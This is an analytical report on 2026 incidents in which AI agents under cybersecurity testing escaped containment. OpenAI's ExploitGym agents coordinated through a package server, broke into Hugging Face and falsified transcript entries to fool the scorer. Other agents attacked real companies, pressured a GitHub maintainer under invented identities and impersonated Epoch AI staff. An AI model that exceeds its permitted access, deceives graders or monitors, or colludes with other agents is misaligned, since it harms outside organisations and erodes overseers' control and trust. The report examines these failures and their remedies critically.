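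The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent attacks a program and proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test and relied on a sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. The agents could still install software through a package server, an internal machine that fetched programs from outside and stored copies. Many training and test runs used this server with the same credentials.

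OpenAI published its account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August 2026. The same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had spent six days at OpenAI's offices under terms that let the company remove confidential details. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

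### The warnings and the decisions

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving each other notes on the package server | Nobody, according to OpenAI's account | – |
| About 26 May | Agents got around the block on internet access | An internal team saw an agent using the notes, and cases of disallowed access | OpenAI reports no decision |
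| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | A security tool alerted responders, who traced the scan to ExploitGym and found the notes | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use made the server unavailable | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took the server offline and built a new one |
| 7 July | Repairs were complete | – | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
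| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It locked the agents out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | OpenAI staff learned of it | The next day they asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool alerted responders | They began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
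| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely |

The trouble began on 8 May during ordinary training, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file wrote a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents the credentials to do this, so they did not need to exploit a flaw.

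OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But an internal team had seen an agent using it in May, and responders had found it again on 27 June.

The advice of 27 June is more understandable than it looks in hindsight, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, and a network scan could have looked like normal test activity. But the responders had also found that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages and using the server to reach the wider network, which was evidence that the containment had failed. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, but responders did not discover this until after the outage.

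OpenAI took the outage much more seriously. It revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route they had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. It resumed the tests two days after discovering the takeover, without establishing why its agents kept looking for weaknesses. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents got out again through the rebuilt server.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling a single unit to having administrator access on several computer clusters in less than 13 hours.

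Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a system that sorts through security data with language models, according to Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach*. It publicly described the attacker as an autonomous AI system but did not know whose it was. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that OpenAI staff did not know for several days that their own agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer.

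In the hours between the alert of 19 July and the first attempts to stop the runs, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets on OpenAI's own systems. The delay could have been just as long if the agents had been attacking someone else.

No one at OpenAI ended the attack on Hugging Face either. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect an unrelated process shut them down, but could not identify it. Hugging Face removed the rest the following day.

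### Why the agents looked for a way out

This happened partly because training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It copied the hidden original and received the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

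That model was also in training while the message board and the unauthorised internet access were available, so training could reward agents for using them. The failure to act on the May warning therefore probably affected what the model learned, as well as leaving a gap in security. Closing the gap later would not undo that learning.

OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate and persist, which helps with long tasks. Its models normally collaborate through an official messaging tool, but in rare cases during training, some learned to use improvised channels when that tool was unavailable. In ExploitGym, OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its public products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board.

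Many of the agents were also working on tasks that nobody may be able to solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This does not show how much of the effect came from impossibility itself, because agents with unsolvable tasks also had more reason to keep working until their time ran out. But it suggests that OpenAI could have taken an easy precaution, either checking for impossible tasks before running the test or giving agents credit for correctly reporting one. Removing every unsolved task would be a poor solution, because some may only be difficult, and a test of dangerous capabilities needs difficult tasks.

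### Scale and motive

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They also found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, including more than 90% of those already active on the board when the attack began.

OpenAI says the agents' motive was to find the solutions to their tasks online, but the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal answers. But the published description of ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the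 wrong way, so they did not simply submit the flags they had calculated.

OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated. Much of the attack on Hugging Face was therefore an attempt to get past a check that was not running. The missing check was also a defect in the test, because a model that cheated could have scored as well as one that succeeded.

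Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway, on the grounds that it would help the other agents. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents with little working time left ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that other agents could learn from the results. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training in collaboration might explain why agents followed requests from the board, but testing this was beyond the scope of the investigation.

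These descriptions call for some caution because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. There were about 1,300 of them, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing, and Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The number of agents on the board is more reliable, because it comes largely from a simple text search.

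### False entries in the agents' records

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96. A transcript contains an agent's reasoning, its commands and the results it receives. The agents had tampered with the system that carries out commands, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the examples the researchers found were small and obvious tests. The agents' reasoning indicated that they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

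OpenAI admits that its models tried to erase or alter their records, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see."

These statements are compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed the stored log afterwards, since an unchanged log can still contain a false entry. Wijk and colleagues found no successful case of such a change either, though they could not rule it out.

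However, OpenAI's wording is broader than this. The transcripts that the investigators obtained from OpenAI contained the false results, so if OpenAI's monitors read the same transcripts, some of what they read was false. OpenAI may have meant different attempts, since it makes the statement while discussing training as well as testing. The safest conclusion is that the agents put some false information into the stored records but did not rewrite them.

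A monitor could probably still have detected the deception. Agents had to prepare it in steps that the transcript recorded, and they made little effort to disguise their reasoning. A monitor that looked only at later commands and results would have been much easier to fool.

### Whether to blame security, training or management

Many security specialists saw the incident as a failure of containment. According to Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), which summarised reporting by TechCrunch, the security researcher Martin Boone said an isolated test environment should have no physical connection to the internet. Jake Williams, another specialist, called the incident a huge control failure by OpenAI.

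OpenAI points out that the agents exploited flaws in the package server that nobody had known about. This is a weak defence, because anyone testing how well models attack software should expect them to find new flaws in the software around them. OpenAI also had reason to expect models this capable. Barry says in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and existing tests had led Epoch AI, a research group, to think that leading models could carry out such an attack.

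A better sandbox would probably have protected Hugging Face in July, but it would not have changed the agents, which found another way out within two days of the repair. This supports calling the incident an alignment failure, meaning that the models pursued something other than what their developers intended. OpenAI itself describes their behaviour as misaligned.

The writer Cal Newport disagrees, arguing that there was nothing "rogue" about ExploitGym systems getting around restrictions and breaking into servers, because that is exactly what they are for. He blames OpenAI's sloppiness. But each agent was instructed to use one specified flaw against its target and told that other methods would fail. It was not asked to attack Hugging Face. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus makes the more limited point that the system was trying to cheat on a test and had not invented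 a goal of its own. This is reassuring about the agents' motives, but it makes little difference to a company whose servers are under attack.

Other critics object that talk of rogue AI lets the company avoid blame. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who now works at the AI Now Institute, said the incident showed OpenAI "sidelining very basic engineering practices and accountability". Fortune (2026) argued that describing models as rogues that escape is convenient for the companies responsible for them. Khlaaf's claim that basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the incident is probably too confident, given the unknown flaws. But OpenAI did not need to predict those flaws to stop the run on 27 June or to keep the tests closed on 7 July.

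Resuming the tests seems the more serious mistake. On 27 June, on-call staff were interpreting an ambiguous alert, but by 7 July OpenAI knew that someone had taken administrator control of a server meant to help contain its agents. Waiting would have delayed some research, but the model mainly responsible for the attack was not intended for release, so no launch depended on its results. If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June and restarted it two days later with one flaw fixed, the result might have been much the same.

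The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls the incident a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are almost inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. The term fits how the shared server, the impossible tasks and the collaborative training combined, but it fits the weeks before the attack less well. Normal accidents are hard to prevent because people cannot understand what is happening in time, whereas OpenAI's responders had traced the problem to the right test two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

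Poor security let the agents out, and training made them likely to try. OpenAI's decisions contributed to both, and to the failure to act on the warnings. Better containment and training are worth having, but they take time and may fail, whereas OpenAI could have stopped the tests immediately.

### Whether production safeguards would have stopped the attack

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Its evidence concerns several kinds of safeguard:

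- The classifiers that block dangerous requests would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym responses.
- The standing instructions and software that customers use with Codex, its programming agent, could reduce attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of their usual level.
- An automatic reviewer, which examines commands that need special permission, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attack transcript that OpenAI tested.

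The classifier result is of little use for understanding this incident. Every ExploitGym task involves hacking, so a classifier that flags hacking would also flag an agent doing what OpenAI wanted.

The result for Codex's instructions is more impressive, but it comes from preliminary experiments by OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safe. Even a large reduction may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. As a rough illustration, 1% of the 700 agents in the attack is seven, and a single agent found the credentials that the others used. But seven agents might never have found each other or worked together so effectively. Marcus thinks the missing safeguards might have prevented the attack, but he warns that people have found ways past every such safeguard so far.

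The automatic reviewer is the most relevant, because a developer can use it to block attempts to leave the sandbox while still allowing attacks on the assigned target. OpenAI makes a similar claim for its monitoring of models' reasoning, which it has since expanded and says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This seems plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But responders let the run continue after an alert on 27 June, so another alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently.

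Whatever their exact effect, these safeguards protected customers from a released model while a less familiar and more persistent model ran without them. Research may need different safeguards from a product, but not necessarily fewer.

Product safeguards can also hinder defence. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because safeguards prevented commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, from helping, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity classifiers.

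### A model that OpenAI paused in time

OpenAI had handled another experimental system, its model for long tasks, much better. It had paused internal use of the model, and on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, it reported that it had restored staff access under closer monitoring.

Different conditions probably explain much of the contrast. Employees were using the long-task model for their own work, so someone was likely to notice when it did something strange. The ExploitGym agents had no such users, and there were tens of thousands of them, too many for anyone to follow. OpenAI's automatic monitoring of models' reasoning had also focused on programming agents that its staff used, rather than on research runs like these.

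Ordinary security tools can partly fill this gap. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that security alerts had exposed the behaviour of ROME, an agent they were training. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June and 19 July also came from a cybersecurity tool that was not designed to detect misbehaving AI. These tools can show unusual activity on a network, but someone still has to recognise that an agent is causing it and decide whether the agent's behaviour is acceptable.

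### OpenAI's remedies and pauses

OpenAI's August 2026 plan covered containment, monitoring, training and incident response. The company had already made some of the changes and promised the rest.

| Weakness in July | OpenAI's response | Status on 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could reach the internet through a shared server | Remove the server from the environment where agents run, and put separate network barriers around high-risk runs | Server removed; wider changes under way |
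| Research runs lacked monitoring of models' reasoning | Extend it to training and tests of leading models, and eventually to every run in which a model uses tools | Expanded, but not yet complete |
| Responders took hours to stop the runs | Build tools that can find and halt a type of test across the company, and end a run if nobody answers an alert | In development |
| Training rewarded agents for getting around restrictions | Penalise such behaviour, and set thresholds for stopping a training run | Under way |
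| Staff saw warnings but did not stop the tests | Define which behaviour staff must escalate, and who can pause a run | In development |

The barriers around high-risk runs are a sensible response, because they no longer all depend on the same server. OpenAI also plans to have its own models search continuously for weaknesses, and they may find flaws before a misbehaving agent does.

The rules on escalation matter most for what happened on 27 June, and they were among the least developed. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI did detect the problem that day. Whoever was on call would not have had to make a difficult judgement if a rule had required staff to stop any run whose agents communicated without permission or reached systems they should not. Some stops would be unnecessary, but that is acceptable for a test without refusals or filters.

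OpenAI's account is much more detailed about the agents than about the people. The company reports the minute when an agent posted its first note, but not why on-call staff thought the run could continue, who approved the restart on 7 July, or what that person knew. It says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents and admits that some early signals could have led to faster action. Its internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have reviewed the investigation and the remedies.

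By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every run that used the research model or closely related models. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It moved the copies into restricted storage and allowed related work to resume only case by case. On 29 July, it found another version still in use. This suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete list of where its experimental models were running, which it would need to make any pause effective.

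In early August, OpenAI delayed Astra, its next major model, because it could not rule out that the model could carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, according to SmarterX. It also paused internal work on Astra that lacked the new safeguards. Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, though on 19 July a related model had regained administrator control of OpenAI's package server, using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. The delay contrasted with OpenAI's decision in June to let a test continue after its own staff had found agents outside the test's limits.

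## Outside evaluators whose tests reached real systems

Developers bring in outside evaluators partly so that someone other than a model's makers examines it. In 2026, during tests that some of these evaluators had built or run, agents broke into three organisations' computers, tried to get malicious code into a public software project and searched a research group's website for administrator passwords.

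The testers had intended to give their agents different levels of access. Anthropic and its contractor Irregular believed their agents had no internet connection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, deliberately gave its agents open internet access. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, let its agents use another organisation's live website without asking first.

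### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

Irregular builds imitation company networks where developers can test how well their models hack. As in ExploitGym, an agent had to retrieve a hidden flag, here by breaking into another machine on the fictional network. Anthropic told its Claude models that the network was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but the machines were online.

The earliest intrusions date from April, and neither company noticed them for about three months. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July, and the same day staff found signs of internet access and stopped all the company's cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July they had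 identified three incidents. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations. It had reached two of the three when it published its account on 30 July, and neither organisation had noticed the intrusion.

The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them led to an intrusion.

| Model | Runs | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
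|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials from a real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's infrastructure | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
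| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it comes across a real target, because most of the agents presumably stayed on the fictional network and never encountered one.

Mythos 5 published its package on the public registry for Python packages to get a fictional company to install it. The security company, which the model had not targeted, ran the package because its scanner routinely installs new ones to check them for malware. The registry's own defences removed the package after about an hour, as nobody at Anthropic or Irregular was watching the run closely enough to do so.

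### How far the false instruction explains the attacks

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they were offline and asked them to attack a target, and hacking exercises often contain realistic details. A model that came across a realistic company website therefore had some reason to think it was part of the exercise.

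This explanation is weakest for Opus 4.7, whose written reasoning in all four runs showed that it recognised a real system. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but reports that assumption in only two of the runs.

Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to judge. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was not on the real internet, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. After many failed attempts, it opened the accounts it needed. Anthropic thinks a human participant would have realised from this effort that the registry was real. The company accepts that the behaviour was not good enough, whatever the model believed.

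Only the newest of the three models stopped on its own, and by then it had already broken into a company's systems. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns against concluding much from it. Each model faced a different scenario, so the difference in behaviour could reflect the models' judgement or the evidence each one saw.

### Who was supposed to check the connection

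Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which suggests that the two companies had different ideas of the correct setup. It also calls the connection a misconfiguration, which means that someone set up a machine incorrectly. In either case, Anthropic wrote instructions that promised isolation, Irregular built the network that was supposed to provide it, and neither confirmed that it did. Before each run, they could have had a program try to reach an outside address from the agent's machine and cancelled the run if it succeeded.

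Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes another mistake, apparently in the exercise that Opus 4.7 attempted. An engineering team had given the fictional target a name that matched a real web domain. Irregular normally checks for this but missed the match because the domain was not widely known. The company also points out that its instructions gave the agents the target's internal addresses, and that only a handful went after the real domain. Anthropic says its prompt set no limits on where the agents could look. Both can be true, because the agents were told where to find the target but not which places to avoid.

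According to Anthropic, either company could have caught the problem by reading the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Dividing the work between them probably made this less likely. A developer may assume that a specialist in hacking tests has secured its own network, while the specialist may assume that the developer will notice strange behaviour in its own model.

Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is sensible, because the developer decides who may run its model without safeguards and can refuse until it has seen proof of isolation. It leaves open who should tell the victims. Anthropic contacted the organisations its own models had entered, but after an OpenAI model attacked a real website in another of Irregular's tests, Irregular notified those affected, according to the software company Hexnode.

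Irregular also needed to know quickly, because it was running tests for several developers. Anthropic says it notified Irregular three days after identifying the incidents and four days after stopping its own tests. If other clients' tests had the same open connection, more agents could have used it during those days.

### Other developers' models

The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that models being tested for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all attacked real organisations from Irregular's networks. In the OpenAI case, which closely resembles that of Opus 4.7, a fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the model exploited a basic weakness in the live site and used credentials it found.

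Less is known about Meta and Google. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari names Meta's Muse Spark as the model in one such incident. DT Next reports in *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* that both companies have acknowledged incidents similar to OpenAI's.

Anthropic uses outside partners because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone. A specialist contractor can also correct a mistake for every client, but the mistake itself affects every client too. A developer that hires the same firm as its competitors gets a second opinion on its model, though the competitors' tests may have the same flaw as its own.

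Irregular published an account of the failures on 14 August without saying how many of its tests had ended in an attack on a real system. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, called the account heavy on "marketing spin" and said its wording made several intrusions sound like one. Irregular could give a total without naming its clients, to whom it may owe confidentiality. Without a total, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's six runs were most of the problem or a small part of it.

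The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. More companies have since disclosed incidents, which weakens that caution. But several of the incidents trace back to one contractor's networks, so there were fewer separate mistakes than affected developers.

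### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the first day of its search, before it knew how serious the incidents were. OpenAI had responded much more slowly in June and July. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September, the company disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

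Anthropic uses these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Unlike pausing a product, pausing the tests while still releasing models would protect outsiders from the tests but leave a company knowing less about what its customers could do with those models. A pause in testing is therefore most useful if it is short and the company uses it to fix the test environment.

### Open internet access at the AI Security Institute

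In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks, one established and one new, by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its staff had knowingly given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. The agents ran inside a sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out of it.

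Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's approval. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

Nine runs in 43 is a high proportion, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used this material. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity by one agent.

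That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review software. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to people to get them or their AI coding tools to run the malicious code.

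AISI's security team noticed on the morning of 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's record within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. AISI's response after the alert was much better than OpenAI's, but the agents had been active since 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had not built a monitor for the evaluation itself.

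AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect. Harm was avoided mainly because a maintainer read the code carefully and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's safeguards contributed little. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Although the code was never accepted, the maintainer still had to deal with a campaign by invented people.

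### AISI's reasons and the developers' objection

AISI wanted to know what the models could do for a capable attacker, who would have internet access and might get past the filters. The agents also needed the internet to download tools. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it now says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. An obvious occasion to do so came on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, four days before AISI's agents began acting outside their task.

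The need for tools was a weak reason for allowing access to the whole internet. AISI could have copied common tools into the sandbox beforehand and allowed downloads only from a short list of sites. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so its hacking tests had the loosest network rules even though they were the most likely to produce an attack.

Anthropic stressed afterwards that AISI had disabled the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models, and it says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in the Irregular incidents. AISI agrees that its test conditions did not reflect how the public uses these models, and says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. This is a good reason not to use the incidents to estimate the risk from an ordinary Claude account, but it did not help the maintainer, who had to deal with the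 version without safeguards. Anthropic also runs its own hacking tests without safeguards.

The task itself probably contributed. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so correcting the instructions would not have been enough.

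AISI now plans to require a specific justification for internet access, monitor runs live and check that each task is solvable. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, goes further and proposes that evaluators never switch classifiers off completely, but weaken them gradually as monitoring improves. Even a partly weakened classifier would distort the measurement, but evaluators could apply the same gradual approach to the order of their tests, starting with the safeguards on and removing them only after the first runs have stayed within their limits.

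NSFOCUS also recommends a proposal it attributes to OpenAI, under which the developer, the evaluator and a regulator would agree on the scope, stopping conditions and emergency procedures of a high-risk test. This would have exposed the confusion between Anthropic and Irregular. The proposal is less attractive for AISI, because a developer could use its veto to weaken a government test of the developer's own product. AISI could avoid this by letting developers comment on containment but making the final decision itself.

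### What replaying the attack showed

AISI was at first unsure how fully Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real people, according to a passage Willison quotes from AISI's technical report. If the model had sincerely believed it was in a simulation, clearer instructions might prevent another attack.

Kumari summarises further findings that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. In AISI's investigation, Mythos 5 kept trying to attack its targets even after being told repeatedly that they were real people with no connection to the test. When asked whether going ahead would cause harm, it often acknowledged the risk and went ahead anyway. In its reasoning, it frequently justified continuing by treating real targets as simulated.

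Anthropic also replayed the GitHub case, restarting a model from a chosen point in the recorded run to see what it did next. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions.

The 83% applies only to continuations from one point in one run, after Mythos 5 had already failed to solve the challenge by the intended route. It is not the chance that the model will attack someone in an ordinary task, or even in another hacking test. The comparison between models is more useful, but it may not be quite fair, because the other models had to continue from a record that Mythos 5 had produced. They might not have reached the same point themselves.

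Even so, these results weaken Anthropic's July explanation. Wrong information about the internet could have misled Mythos 5 in Irregular's test, but in AISI's later experiments correct information did not stop it. A model that has been through many simulations may have learned to doubt any claim that a target is real, and it may also use that doubt when doing so helps with the task. Its written reasoning would look much the same in both cases. An evaluator therefore can't rely on an instruction to keep an agent away from outsiders.

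AISI found that other models also carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects, in simulated tests that could not harm anyone outside.

### Trajectory Labs' agents and Epoch AI's website

By October, OpenAI had publicly described how impossible tasks contributed to the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had urged other developers to review their tests, and AISI had warned evaluators to assume that a capable model might exceed its instructions. Trajectory Labs nevertheless gave agents an impossible task and access to a live website.

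Trajectory Labs wanted to know how agents would behave when they could not succeed and had standing orders never to stop or give up. It said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It asked them for the official answers to ten problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, but the problems did not exist, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. The agents could search Epoch's website.

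On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's website for administrator credentials and restricted evaluation records. (Punto Informatico gives 80 agents, which may be the total for the experiment.) Epoch's staff noticed the traffic and opened a channel for the agents to message them. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages in three hours. In some of the messages, the agents claimed to be Epoch employees. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI counts three such events in October and says the agents accessed no private data.

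Epoch learned the next day who was behind the traffic. It agreed to let Trajectory Labs continue the experiment on a local copy of the site. The agents discovered that the site was a copy and got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs blocked the address the agents were using, but they found another. It then blocked all direct connections to Epoch, but one agent still retrieved public pages through an outside service. The agents had also set up a shared message board, as OpenAI's agents had, and exchanged advice on getting past the restrictions.

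Epoch had agreed only to a test on a copy of its site, so its consent did not cover these later contacts with the live one. Trajectory Labs could not confine the test to the copy. It was adding restrictions one at a time, each in response to the last failure, while the agents had orders to keep going. It would have been safer to start with no outside connection and add access only if the research question required it. Trajectory Labs instead moved its agents to fully isolated environments only in the last phase. Some of them then tried to disable a fake control that appeared to block the network, which gave Trajectory Labs useful evidence about their behaviour without exposing anyone to an attack.

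Testing on a copy of the site first would also have been sensible. Agents may behave differently when they recognise a copy, but researchers could still have recorded their attempts to reach the original from inside a sealed environment.

Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that this test, unlike those at Irregular and AISI, was not a hacking exercise and was run with the model's built-in safeguards on. If so, the developers' point about safeguards is less reassuring, because the safeguards in one company's product evidently did not stop its agents from impersonating people and probing a website. Epoch relies on Trajectory Labs for the model's identity and has not verified it. Conclusions about Gemini in particular would require checking Google's records of the requests.

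Trajectory Labs says it never asked the agents to break in or impersonate anyone. It admits it should have obtained Epoch's permission beforehand and had more protections. It suspended its tests on 2 November and now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to hacking.

### Who approved the tests and who watched them

None of these organisations has published the equivalent of an ethics committee's decision. In its account, Anthropic describes what it and Irregular could have checked, but not who approved the tests or what evidence of isolation that person saw. AISI says it had earlier accepted the risk, but not who made that decision. It declined Scientific American's request for an interview about the incident, and the government did not make its staff available either. AISI had disclosed the incident itself and in some detail, but a public body should be able to say who decided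 that its agents could have access to the whole internet.

Epoch could have refused Trajectory Labs' original test or asked for a copy of the site from the start, but nobody asked it.

Live monitoring was not much better. Anthropic lists real-time log monitoring among the measures that would have helped, and AISI was not watching its evaluation as it ran. On the first day of the Trajectory Labs experiment, staff of the website the agents were probing seem to have followed them more closely than anyone else. Trajectory Labs evidently saw enough later to impose new restrictions, but it let the agents continue after the first ones failed.

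In a closed network, a monitor can stop the run whenever an agent makes an outside connection. AISI could not use this rule because it let its agents go online, so a monitor would have had to distinguish a download from an attack.

### Whether the people affected were research subjects

As with the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, an AI system with a false identity tried to change the GitHub maintainer's mind in a test the maintainer had never agreed to join.

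Existing research rules probably do not cover the maintainer. US rules for federally funded research, for example, define a human subject as a living person *about whom* a researcher obtains information, and AISI was studying its agents, not the maintainer. The Zurich researchers planned to deceive people and measured whether it worked, whereas AISI neither planned nor expected the deception. An ethics committee reviewing AISI's plan in early July would have read about an attack on a simulated network and might reasonably have concluded that no people were involved.

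That defence becomes weaker with each incident. An evaluator who now gives a persistent agent open internet access can foresee that it may approach strangers, and the risk to them is the same whether or not they are the object of the study. Requiring an ethics committee's review only when agents can contact people outside the test would make more sense than reviewing every hacking test, which would be slow and mostly pointless because a sealed test affects nobody. Evaluators could avoid the review by sealing their tests, which would give them a reason to do so.

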